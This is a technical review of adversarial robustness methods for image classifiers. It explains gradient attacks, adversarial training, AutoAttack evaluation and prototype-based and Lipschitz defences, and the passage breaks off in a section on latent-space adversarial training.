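# Transferring adversarial robustness methods from image classifiers to audio, text and faces

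## Adversarial training and what it assumes about images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, includes a picture that an image classifier called VGG-19 labelled a robin with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, too little for a person to notice, the classifier mislabelled the bird.

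Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving right answers on inputs that an attack has altered. Researchers have tested most of the many proposed defences on a few image datasets, mainly MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in ten and a hundred classes), and less often on the much larger ImageNet. Some of these defences shape a network's internal representation of its input, and their inventors often name speech or language as the next application. How well such a defence transfers depends on what it assumes about images. Much of what it assumes comes from adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs that an attack has just altered.

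### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and chooses the class by the score's sign. Suppose it has 1,000 inputs and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker who may shift each input by at most 0.03 can lower the score by shifting every input by 0.03 in the direction opposite to its weight's sign. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003, but all 1,000 together lower it by 0.3. A clean score of 0.2 becomes −0.1, and the class flips. Random noise of the same size is nearly harmless because the shifts mostly cancel out. If a coin toss decides the direction of each shift, the score typically moves by about 0.01.

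The argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). If a model has n inputs with an average weight size of m, and each input can change by at most ε, the score can move by ε·m·n, which grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. On a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the paper's attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

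Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. That extension is disputed. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted but offered a different one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then found that many of the network's linear pieces tend to lie between an image and its adversarial version, which contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around a given input. The arithmetic above is exact for linear models, but for deep networks it is best taken as an intuition for why having many inputs helps an attacker.

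### Norms and attacks

An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one, so a claim of robustness must specify a perturbation budget, ε, and the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single input, and the ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation in the linear example has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.95. An ℓ2 budget of 0.95 would also allow an attacker to change one input by 0.95, which an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 forbids, although in this example that change would move the score by less than 0.01. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet.

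Finding a damaging perturbation inside the budget is an optimisation problem. Training a network already relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and on backpropagation, which computes how the loss responds to each weight. The same computation can continue back to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses that gradient once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

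Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. Each pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear classifier this reproduces the attack described above exactly. On a deep network a single large step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

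$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, and Π is the projection onto S. For an ℓ∞ bound of ε, the projection clips every pixel to within ε of its original value.

Both methods need the network's weights. A white-box attacker has them, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Hiding the weights gives only limited protection. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) explains that an attacker can query the hidden model, train a substitute on its outputs, and run a gradient attack on the substitute. The resulting adversarial examples often fool the original model too, because different networks tend to misclassify the same ones. Using adversarial examples computed on one model against another is called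 a transfer attack.

### Training on attacked inputs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner step, the maximum, attacks the current network by searching for the allowed perturbation δ that makes its loss on one training example as high as possible. The outer step, the minimum, adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data distribution 𝒟. In practice, for each small batch of images, the procedure runs a few steps of PGD, then updates the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data with their original labels.

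Mądry and colleagues found that one run of PGD was about as good as another, even though the inner problem has many separate local maxima. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Networks trained with a weaker attack, FGSM, and a large perturbation budget learned to handle FGSM examples but showed no robustness to PGD. Small networks also failed, giving every image the same class.

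In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a large CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially reached 87.3% clean accuracy (on unaltered images) and 45.8% robust accuracy (on images attacked with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255). The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that sacrifice adjustable. They split the error under attack into two parts: the natural error, which is the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong, and the boundary error, which is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed perturbation to carry them across. The two can conflict. In a toy problem where the correct label alternates between strips of width ε, the perfect classifier makes no natural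 errors and fails on every input under attack, while a classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time in both cases. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's output. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises any difference between the output on a clean input and the output on its attacked version x', without using the label. The weight 1/λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. On CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased a mid-sized network's accuracy under PGD from 26.53% to 50.64% and reduced its clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72%. On the easier MNIST digits, the same change reduced clean accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues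 also report that adversarial training typically runs more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

Adversarial training and TRADES both act on the network's output. A classifier computes that output in two stages, as described in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2025). A feature extractor first turns the input into a vector of numbers, called its embedding. A final layer then compares the embedding with one weight vector per class and gives the best match the highest probability. Embeddings and other internal activations lie in the latent space. A prototype is a learned point in that space that stands for a class or part of one. Some defences add a loss that pulls embeddings towards their class's prototype, and others train the network against perturbations in the latent space.

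### Why robustness is hard to measure

A defence can score well because the model resists the attack or because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. Gradient masking causes the second kind of result by giving the attacker misleading gradients. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven depended on some form of masking. Some contained operations with no usable derivative, some randomised their computation, and others ran it through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The nine also included the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, whose robustness claims held up.

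Signs of gradient masking include one-step attacks beating iterative ones and black-box attacks beating white-box ones, since the stronger attacker should never do worse. Masking can also arise by accident, simply from the scale of the network's class scores. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe a CIFAR-10 network whose raw class scores were so large that the gradient of the usual loss rounded to zero at almost every pixel. A gradient attack on that loss left accuracy at 79.67%, slightly below the 81.30% on clean images. Dividing all the scores by a constant changes none of the network's decisions, but it made the attack far more effective. A broader set of attacks reduced accuracy to 40.22%.

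That set is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built to need no tuning. It has four components:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses no gradients

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the accuracy was more than ten points lower. Plain PGD still overestimates robustness. For eleven ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was 2.3 to 6 points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

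AutoAttack is a minimum standard, as its makers say. A stricter test is the adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* therefore ranks models by AutoAttack and also invites adaptive evaluations. TRADES needs such scrutiny too. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) concerns cases in which measurements overstate the robustness the method achieves.

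The table gives AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (7.9/255 for TRADES). The first row comes from an early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*). The last row shows the most robust of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel (2026) compared at this budget in *VanillaBench*.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
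|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16 (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.28% |

Robustness has improved, but robust models are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 of them with undefended networks of the same architecture and found that the average gap ranged from 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100.

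### Four conditions that images supply

The formulas above assume four things about the input and the task, all of which hold for image classification. The later sections examine which of them also hold for sound, speech, text, faces and encoders shared by several modalities.

**Inputs vary continuously.** Croce and Hein define the image problem on pixel values anywhere between 0 and 1. This is a mild idealisation, since stored pictures have only 256 levels per colour channel, but a budget of 8/255 still allows 17 levels for most pixel values. PGD can step in whatever direction the gradient points, and the result after clipping is still a picture.

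**Changes with a small norm are roughly the ones people don't notice.** Adversarial training keeps the original label y for the altered input x + δ. This is valid only if the correct label stays the same, which is a safe assumption when nobody can see the change. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ ball as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and called for better measures. The match is loose, since a small rotation hardly matters to a viewer but can be large in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It fails completely when the perturbation budget is large. If every pixel can change by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any photograph into a uniform grey square.

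**Each input has one label from a fixed list.** The loss in the inner step compares the output with a single correct class, and the attack succeeds when another class scores higher. AutoAttack also depends on the list, since two of its components target the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn. A defence that assigns every class a prototype depends on it too, because the classes have to be known when training starts.

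**The loss is differentiable with respect to the input.** An image classifier takes in pixels directly, and backpropagation can pass through every operation between them and the loss. The inner step of adversarial training needs the resulting gradient to search for a perturbation that raises the loss. Athalye and colleagues got past defences that blocked the gradient with a non-differentiable filter by running the filter as usual in the forward pass and substituting a smooth approximation in the backward pass. This method depends on finding a smooth function that behaves much like the part it replaces.

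## Prototype-based robust training on images

A prototype defence assigns each class a point in the latent space and trains the network to place that class's images near it. The idea is that if the classes form tight clusters with wide gaps between them, an attacker has to move an embedding further to reach the wrong cluster.

Suppose two classes have prototypes at (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the classifier chooses the nearer prototype. An image of the first class has the embedding (1.5, 0.5). The boundary between the classes is the diagonal line through (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the embedding lies 0.71 away from it. An attack that moves the embedding to (1, 1) puts it on the boundary. If training had placed the embedding on its prototype, the attacker would have had to move it 1.41, twice as far.

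The perturbation budget, however, limits only how much the attacker may change the image. If a network turns a tiny change in the pixels into a large movement in latent space, wide gaps between classes do not protect it. The early prototype defences widened these gaps without limiting how far embeddings could move, and stronger attacks soon defeated them.

### Early losses and their collapse

In 2016 Wen and colleagues introduced the centre loss for face recognition, which pulls each embedding towards a running centre of its class. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) used the idea to defend against adversarial examples in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because different classes lie close together in latent space. An attacker with a fixed budget can move an image's embedding anywhere in some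 region around it. Let λ be the greatest distance from the centre of that region to its edge. If embeddings of different classes are always more than 2λ apart, their regions cannot overlap, and Mustafa and colleagues concluded that no attack within the budget can succeed.

However, λ depends on the network as much as the margin does. If training doubles every embedding, the margin and λ both double, and the images are exactly as easy to attack as before.

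For an image with embedding f and correct class y, among k classes, their prototype conformity loss is

$$L_{\text{PC}} = \|f - w_y\|_2 - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne y}\Big(\|f - w_j\|_2 + \|w_y - w_j\|_2\Big)$$

where w_j is the learned prototype of class j. The first term pulls the embedding towards its own prototype. The sum pushes it away from all the others and also pushes the prototypes apart. In the two-class example, the loss is −4.24 for the clean embedding and −2.83 for the attacked one. Multiplying all embeddings and prototypes by ten would lower the clean value to −42.4, although every image would keep the same nearest prototype. Nothing in the loss itself discourages this empty kind of improvement.

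Mustafa and colleagues added the loss to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and applied it at several depths of a 110-layer network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 (close to 8/255) and no adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.01% to 13.56% with the loss at the last layer before the classifier, and to 27.23% with it at three layers. Adding adversarial training raised this to 46.7%, with 91.89% clean accuracy. At a budget of 0.02, they reported accuracy ten points higher than with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

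They also found none of the usual signs of gradient masking, and accuracy fell to zero as the attack budget grew. An adaptive attack on the full training loss, including the prototypes, lowered accuracy only from 46.7% to 44.75%.

But their PGD took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Croce and Hein ran PGD on the released CIFAR-10 model for 100 steps with five restarts. Accuracy fell to 17.04% with the same step size and to 4.39% with steps of twice the budget. They describe PGD with such large steps as an informed random search, and suspect that when it works better than smaller steps, the defence has made the loss surface hard to climb by following gradients. AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 0.28%. They list the model's reported accuracy as 32.32%, so it is not the version with the 46.7% headline figure, but the result leaves little reason to trust that figure either.

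*Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reached a similar design from a different argument. Earlier work had suggested that robust classifiers need many more training examples than ordinary classifiers do, and that CIFAR-10 may be too small. Since they could not add images, Pang and colleagues packed the embeddings of the existing images more densely, so that each neighbourhood of the latent space would hold enough examples to learn from.

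Cross-entropy works against such packing because it depends only on the differences between class scores. Suppose that each score in the two-class example is the embedding's length along the direction of the class's prototype. The embedding (1.5, 0.5) then gives the correct class a probability of 0.73, while (15, 5) gives it 0.99995. Cross-entropy therefore rewards the network for sending the embedding far out, well past the prototype at (2, 0). Pang and colleagues replaced it with the Max-Mahalanobis center loss:

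$$L_{\text{MMC}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|f - \mu_y\|_2^2$$

A formula places the centres μ as far apart as possible before training starts, and they stay fixed during training. This avoids a weakness of the original centre loss, which has to be combined with cross-entropy because on its own it lets the embeddings and centres all shrink to zero.

Pang and colleagues reported that the method withstood strong adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues did not consider those attacks adaptive, because they still maximised the cross-entropy of the model's predictions. They found that the largest class score was near 0 and the rest were near −200, a gap wide enough to round the gradient of cross-entropy to zero. Dividing the scores by a constant strengthened the attack slightly, lowering accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and used the fixed class centres as precise targets, minimising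 the squared distance between the embedding and each wrong class's centre in turn. This reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

AutoAttack exposed the same flaw without any knowledge of the defence. Its component that raises cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, but the one whose loss ignores the scale of the scores reduced it to 0.00%. Random search, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 35.82%. A gradient-free attack outperforming the gradient attack on cross-entropy is a classic sign of gradient masking.

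| CIFAR-10 model, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss (Mustafa and colleagues) | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Fixed centres (Pang and colleagues) | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Fixed centres with adversarial training (Pang and colleagues) | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

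Of the 49 models that Croce and Hein tested, eight scored more than 30 percentage points below their reported accuracy, including the first two in the table. The centres kept some robustness only when combined with adversarial training, and the combination did no better than adversarial training alone. This comparison is rough because Pang and colleagues used a much smaller network, but it provides no evidence that the centres helped.

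### Adv-DPNP step by step

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues built adversarial training into their prototype method, Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes (Adv-DPNP), from the start. They criticised earlier methods for keeping separate sets of vectors for the prototypes and the classifier's weights, which can drift apart, and for letting attacked images move the prototypes.

In Adv-DPNP a single vector c_j serves as both the prototype of class j and its classifier weight. At the start of each pass through the training data, the procedure rescales every prototype to the same length α. The probability of class j for an image x with embedding f(x) is

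$$p_j(x) = \frac{\exp\big(c_j^\top f(x)/\alpha\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(c_k^\top f(x)/\alpha\big)}$$

Because the prototypes all have the same length, the class with the highest score also has the nearest prototype. The decision boundaries therefore always lie halfway between prototypes.

The attraction term adds a penalty on the squared distance between the embedding and its own prototype to the usual cross-entropy:

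$$L_{\text{DPP}}(x, y) = -\log p_y(x) + \frac{\lambda_{\text{DPP}}}{2}\,\|f(x) - c_y\|_2^2$$

The repulsion term pushes each of the M prototypes away from its nearest rival, written c_j^neg:

$$L_{\text{DNP}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\|c_j - c_j^{\text{neg}}\big\|_{1/2}^{1/2}$$

The expression inside the sum adds up the square roots of the absolute differences between the two prototypes' coordinates. A square root rises fastest near zero, so the push is strongest when two prototypes are close together.

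The consistency term compares the probabilities for the clean image with those for its attacked version x̃, much as TRADES does:

$$L_{\text{DFA}}(x, \tilde{x}) = \sum_{j} p_j(x)\,\log\frac{p_j(x)}{p_j(\tilde{x})}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they diverge. The full loss over N training images is

$$L = \lambda_{\text{DNP}}L_{\text{DNP}} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\lambda_{\text{DFA}}L_{\text{DFA}}(x, \tilde{x}) + L_{\text{DPP}}(x, y) + L_{\text{DPP}}(\tilde{x}, y)\Big]$$

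The two-class example fits this scheme with α = 2. An attack moves the embedding from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 1). The weights are 0.1 for attraction, 0.1 for repulsion and 2 for consistency, which Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

| Quantity | Clean embedding (1.5, 0.5) | Attacked embedding (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two classes | 1.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Probability of the true class | 0.73 | 0.50 |
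| Cross-entropy | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Squared distance to own prototype | 0.5 | 2 |
| Attraction penalty | 0.025 | 0.1 |

The consistency term is 0.11, or 0.22 after weighting. Half the sum of the cross-entropies, attraction penalties and weighted consistency term is 0.68. The prototypes differ by 2 in each coordinate, so the repulsion term is −2.83, or −0.28 after weighting. The total loss is 0.39.

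The attraction penalty looks negligible at this scale, but it matters more in the experiments, where α was 40. An embedding in the same relative position, at (30, 10) with its prototype at (40, 0), has a squared distance of 200 and an attraction penalty of 10, while its cross-entropy is practically zero. Nearly all of the gradient that moves the embedding then comes from the geometric terms of the loss.

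Both the clean and the attacked image update the feature extractor, which learns to bring (1, 1) back towards (2, 0). Only the clean image's attraction term, which draws the prototype towards the embedding, updates the prototype. In this example, the attacked image's term would pull the prototype twice as hard as the clean one, straight towards the rival class. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues exclude it from the prototype update because they aim to keep the prototypes where the clean data put them.

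They describe the prototypes as learning only from clean data, but their pseudocode includes the consistency term in the prototype update, and the value of that term depends on the attacked image's probabilities. Attacked images can therefore influence the prototypes indirectly, even if no gradient flows through the attacked images' branch.

These loss terms need class labels, embeddings and a way to produce the attacked input x̃, but they don't refer to pixels. For images, x̃ is produced with ten steps of PGD. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues name natural language processing and speech recognition as domains for future work, but don't say how they would produce x̃ there.

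### What the geometry adds

The experiments used ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 in training. The baselines were adversarial training, TRADES, MART and AT-HE. MART gives extra weight to images that the model misclassifies. AT-HE places embeddings and class weights on a sphere and requires an angular margin between classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
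|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.39% | 0.00% | 76.24% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.78% | 48.20% | 57.91% | 24.98% |
| AT-HE | 80.28% | 47.29% | 57.11% | 25.73% |
| TRADES | 81.38% | 49.00% | 57.99% | 25.06% |
| MART | 79.60% | 48.18% | 53.64% | 25.61% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63% | 49.18% | 59.77% | 25.39% |

Adv-DPNP has the best clean accuracy of the robust models on both datasets. Its advantage under AutoAttack is much smaller. On CIFAR-10 it leads TRADES by 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images, and on CIFAR-100 it falls slightly behind AT-HE and MART. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report a single figure for each method, with no spread over repeated training runs, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. They also tuned their own method's loss weights on each dataset but left the baselines at their originally published settings.

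Adv-DPNP's robustness looks real, unlike that of the earlier prototype defences. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 500 lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 53.33% to 52.45%, and using 20 random starts instead of one lowered it by less than half a percentage point. An adaptive attack on the full Adv-DPNP loss was barely stronger than one on cross-entropy. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did not try the attack that had defeated Pang and colleagues' defence, which moves the embedding directly towards the prototype of each wrong class. But AutoAttack comes close to it, because two of its components target each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

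It is harder to say how much of this robustness comes from the geometry, because Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues did not remove the loss terms one at a time. Adv-DPNP combines adversarial training, a TRADES-style consistency term, and prototypes. The baselines show that the first two can reach 49.00% on CIFAR-10 without prototypes.

Their measurements of the latent space offer some indirect evidence. One divides the scatter of embeddings within classes by the scatter between classes, so a lower value means tighter and better separated clusters. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the undefended network has the best value, 0.029, even though AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. Adv-DPNP scores 0.059. Tight clusters of clean images are therefore no evidence of robustness, which helps explain why the early defences could look convincing in plots of their latent space.

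Under a PGD attack, the undefended network's value rises to 0.597, while Adv-DPNP's rises only to 0.084, the lowest of all. Tightness under attack does not track robust accuracy well either. TRADES has much looser clusters under attack than plain adversarial training (0.254 against 0.161) but is more accurate under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP again has the tightest clusters under attack but only the third-best accuracy.

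There is also little room left to push the classes apart. On CIFAR-10, the angle between a prototype and its nearest rival averages 95.3°, while ten directions spread as far apart as possible are about 96.4° from one another. The learned prototypes are therefore spaced almost exactly as Pang and colleagues would have fixed theirs in advance, yet AutoAttack still succeeds on half the images.

The gains are somewhat larger when the test perturbation differs from the attack used in training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD with an ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of all pixel changes, was 55.11%, against 52.39% for the best baseline. On images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and fog, Adv-DPNP was 0.57 points more accurate than plain adversarial training. The results suggest that the prototypes mostly help the model keep its clean accuracy during adversarial training, and add little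 or nothing to its worst-case robustness.

### Several prototypes per class

A single prototype suits a class whose images resemble one another, but many real classes are more varied. *Towards Adversarial Robustness for Multi-Mode Data through Metric Learning* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sorting photographs of people by gender, where each class contains people of many ages, races and expressions. Pulling all the photographs in a class towards one point would force the network to erase real differences between them.

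Their method gives each class several prototypes and adds a loss called SoftTriple to adversarial training. For an embedding f, the similarity to class c is a weighted average over that class's prototypes:

$$S_c = \sum_{k}\frac{\exp\big(f^\top w_c^k/\gamma\big)}{\sum_{m}\exp\big(f^\top w_c^m/\gamma\big)}\; f^\top w_c^k$$

With γ = 0.1, the value Khan and colleagues used, the closest prototype dominates. If a class has two prototypes and the embedding's similarities to them are 0.9 and 0.5, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and S is 0.89 rather than the plain average of 0.7. An image therefore needs to lie near only one of its class's prototypes. The loss pushes the similarity to the correct class above the others by a margin.

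Nobody knows in advance how many prototypes a class needs, so Khan and colleagues start with a generous number, ten per class on CIFAR-10, and merge those that end up close together. To test this, they regrouped the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, so that each new class held several kinds of object. The best model ended with three prototypes for one class and four for the other.

On this two-class version the method beat the strongest competing defence by 2.22 points. The gain was 0.84 points on ordinary CIFAR-10, 1.65 on CIFAR-100 regrouped into ten classes, and 0.43 on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs. The larger gain on the more varied version of CIFAR-10 fits the argument, but Tiny ImageNet, the one dataset whose classes Khan and colleagues considered naturally varied, produced the smallest gain. They also measured robustness with FGSM, PGD and similar gradient attacks,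 not AutoAttack, and results for the earlier prototype losses show how much such figures can shrink.

### Guarantees instead of attacks

The evidence for robustness so far comes from attacks that failed, and a better attack may always appear. For some classifiers, we can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. Such a proof is called a certificate, and nearest-prototype classifiers are unusually easy to certify.

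Let d⁺ be the distance from an input to the nearest prototype of its own class and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by r can increase d⁺ by at most r and decrease d⁻ by at most r, so the decision cannot change if r is smaller than (d⁻ − d⁺)/2. In the two-class example, the clean embedding lies 0.71 from its own prototype and 2.12 from the other, so no move shorter than 0.71, which is exactly its distance from the boundary, can change its class. Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020) and Voráček and Hein (2022) proved guarantees for classifiers of this kind.

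These guarantees apply to the space in which the prototypes lie. When that space is the raw pixels, the certificate covers the changes an attacker can actually make, but accuracy on photographs is poor. Adding a deep network before the prototypes improves accuracy, but the certificate no longer covers changes to the image, because the network may turn a small change in the image into a large change in the embedding. The same gap undermined the argument of Mustafa and colleagues.

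Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, close it with a Lipschitz condition. A network φ is L-Lipschitz around an input x if, for every other input x′,

$$D\big(\varphi(x), \varphi(x')\big) \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

where d measures distance between inputs and D distance between embeddings. In other words, the network never stretches a distance from x by more than a factor of L. Their theorem says that if the prototype classifier is safe against every move of size ε in latent space, the whole system is safe against every change of size ε/L to the input. The proof takes one line: an input within ε/L of x has an embedding within L · ε/L = ε of φ(x), and the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in that range.

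The theorem also shows that the guarantee for the image depends on the ratio of the gap to L, so a wide gap alone is not enough. The example's latent guarantee of 0.71 gives the image a guarantee of 0.71 if L = 1, but only 0.0071 if L = 100. Multiplying all the embeddings and prototypes by ten raises the latent guarantee to 7.1, but it also raises L tenfold, so the guarantee for the image doesn't change.

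To train such a network, Khalid and Paaßen add random Gaussian noise to each image and penalise the network if the two embeddings are further apart than the condition allows:

$$L_{\text{Lipschitz}} = \max\big(0,\; D(\varphi(x), \varphi(x')) - L \cdot d(x, x')\big)$$

This training takes far less computation than adversarial training because it needs no attack, but its condition is much weaker than the theorem's. The theorem covers networks that satisfy the condition for every nearby input. The training checks one random neighbour at a time and only discourages violations, so it does not prove that the theorem applies to a given network. On CIFAR-10 the noise had a standard deviation of 0.03. If pixels run from 0 to 1, noise of that size over an image's 3,072 values has a typical Euclidean length of 1.66, close to the 1.74 of the largest perturbation allowed by an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The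 neighbours are therefore about as far away as an attacked image would be, but in random directions, where changes have little effect on the classification.

Khalid and Paaßen tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. They gave the network either an ordinary final layer or a prototype classifier, and trained each version with and without the Lipschitz penalty. The prototype classifier with the penalty was consistently the most robust, followed by the prototype classifier without it. The ordinary final layer with the penalty was less robust than either. The prototypes do seem to help in this direct comparison, but the only attack was FGSM, the single-step method that Mądry and colleagues had already shown to be a poor guide to robustness. Clean accuracy was also only about 70% on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette.

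Khalid and Paaßen themselves call the robustness unsatisfactory, since changes that a person would ignore still flip the model's answer. They also wanted interpretability, which a prototype classifier offers because the selected prototype serves as an explanation for the decision. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) continues the work, again aiming for both robustness and interpretability.

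The theorem holds for any kind of input with a distance d, not just images, if the network satisfies the Lipschitz condition under d. The guarantee is useful only if inputs a small distance apart have the same correct answer.

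## Latent-space robust training on images

Class prototypes are one way to shape a latent space. Another is to disturb embeddings during training until the network gives the right answer anyway. Researchers use the names "latent" and "embedding-space" adversarial training for three different procedures:

- Change the image so that its embedding moves as far as possible, then train on the changed image.
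- Leave the image alone and add a perturbation directly to the hidden activations.
- Attack the image in the ordinary way, then add a loss on the distances between its embedding and those of clean images.

### Moving the embedding through the image

Ordinary adversarial training uses the correct label to compute each attack. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, warned that the perturbation can then carry traces of that label. The network may learn to read the label from the perturbation and ignore the picture, a problem known as label leaking. Their method, feature scattering, attacks without labels. It treats the embeddings of a whole batch of n images as a cloud of points and searches for changes that move the cloud as far as possible:

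$$\max_{\|x'_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\; \min_{T}\; \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,\Big(1 - \cos\big(f(x_i), f(x'_j)\big)\Big)$$

Here f(x) is the network's output just before it is converted to probabilities, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two such vectors. The inner minimum is the optimal-transport distance, the lowest total cost of moving the clean points onto the attacked points. T_ij is the weight moved from clean point i to attacked point j, and each point has weight 1/n.

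Suppose a batch has two images with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attack swaps them. Each embedding turns by 90°, so the average cosine distance between an image and its attacked version is 1. The optimal-transport distance is 0 because the set of embeddings is unchanged. Feature scattering maximizes the optimal-transport distance, so it favors perturbations that change the overall distribution of embeddings over ones that only swap them.

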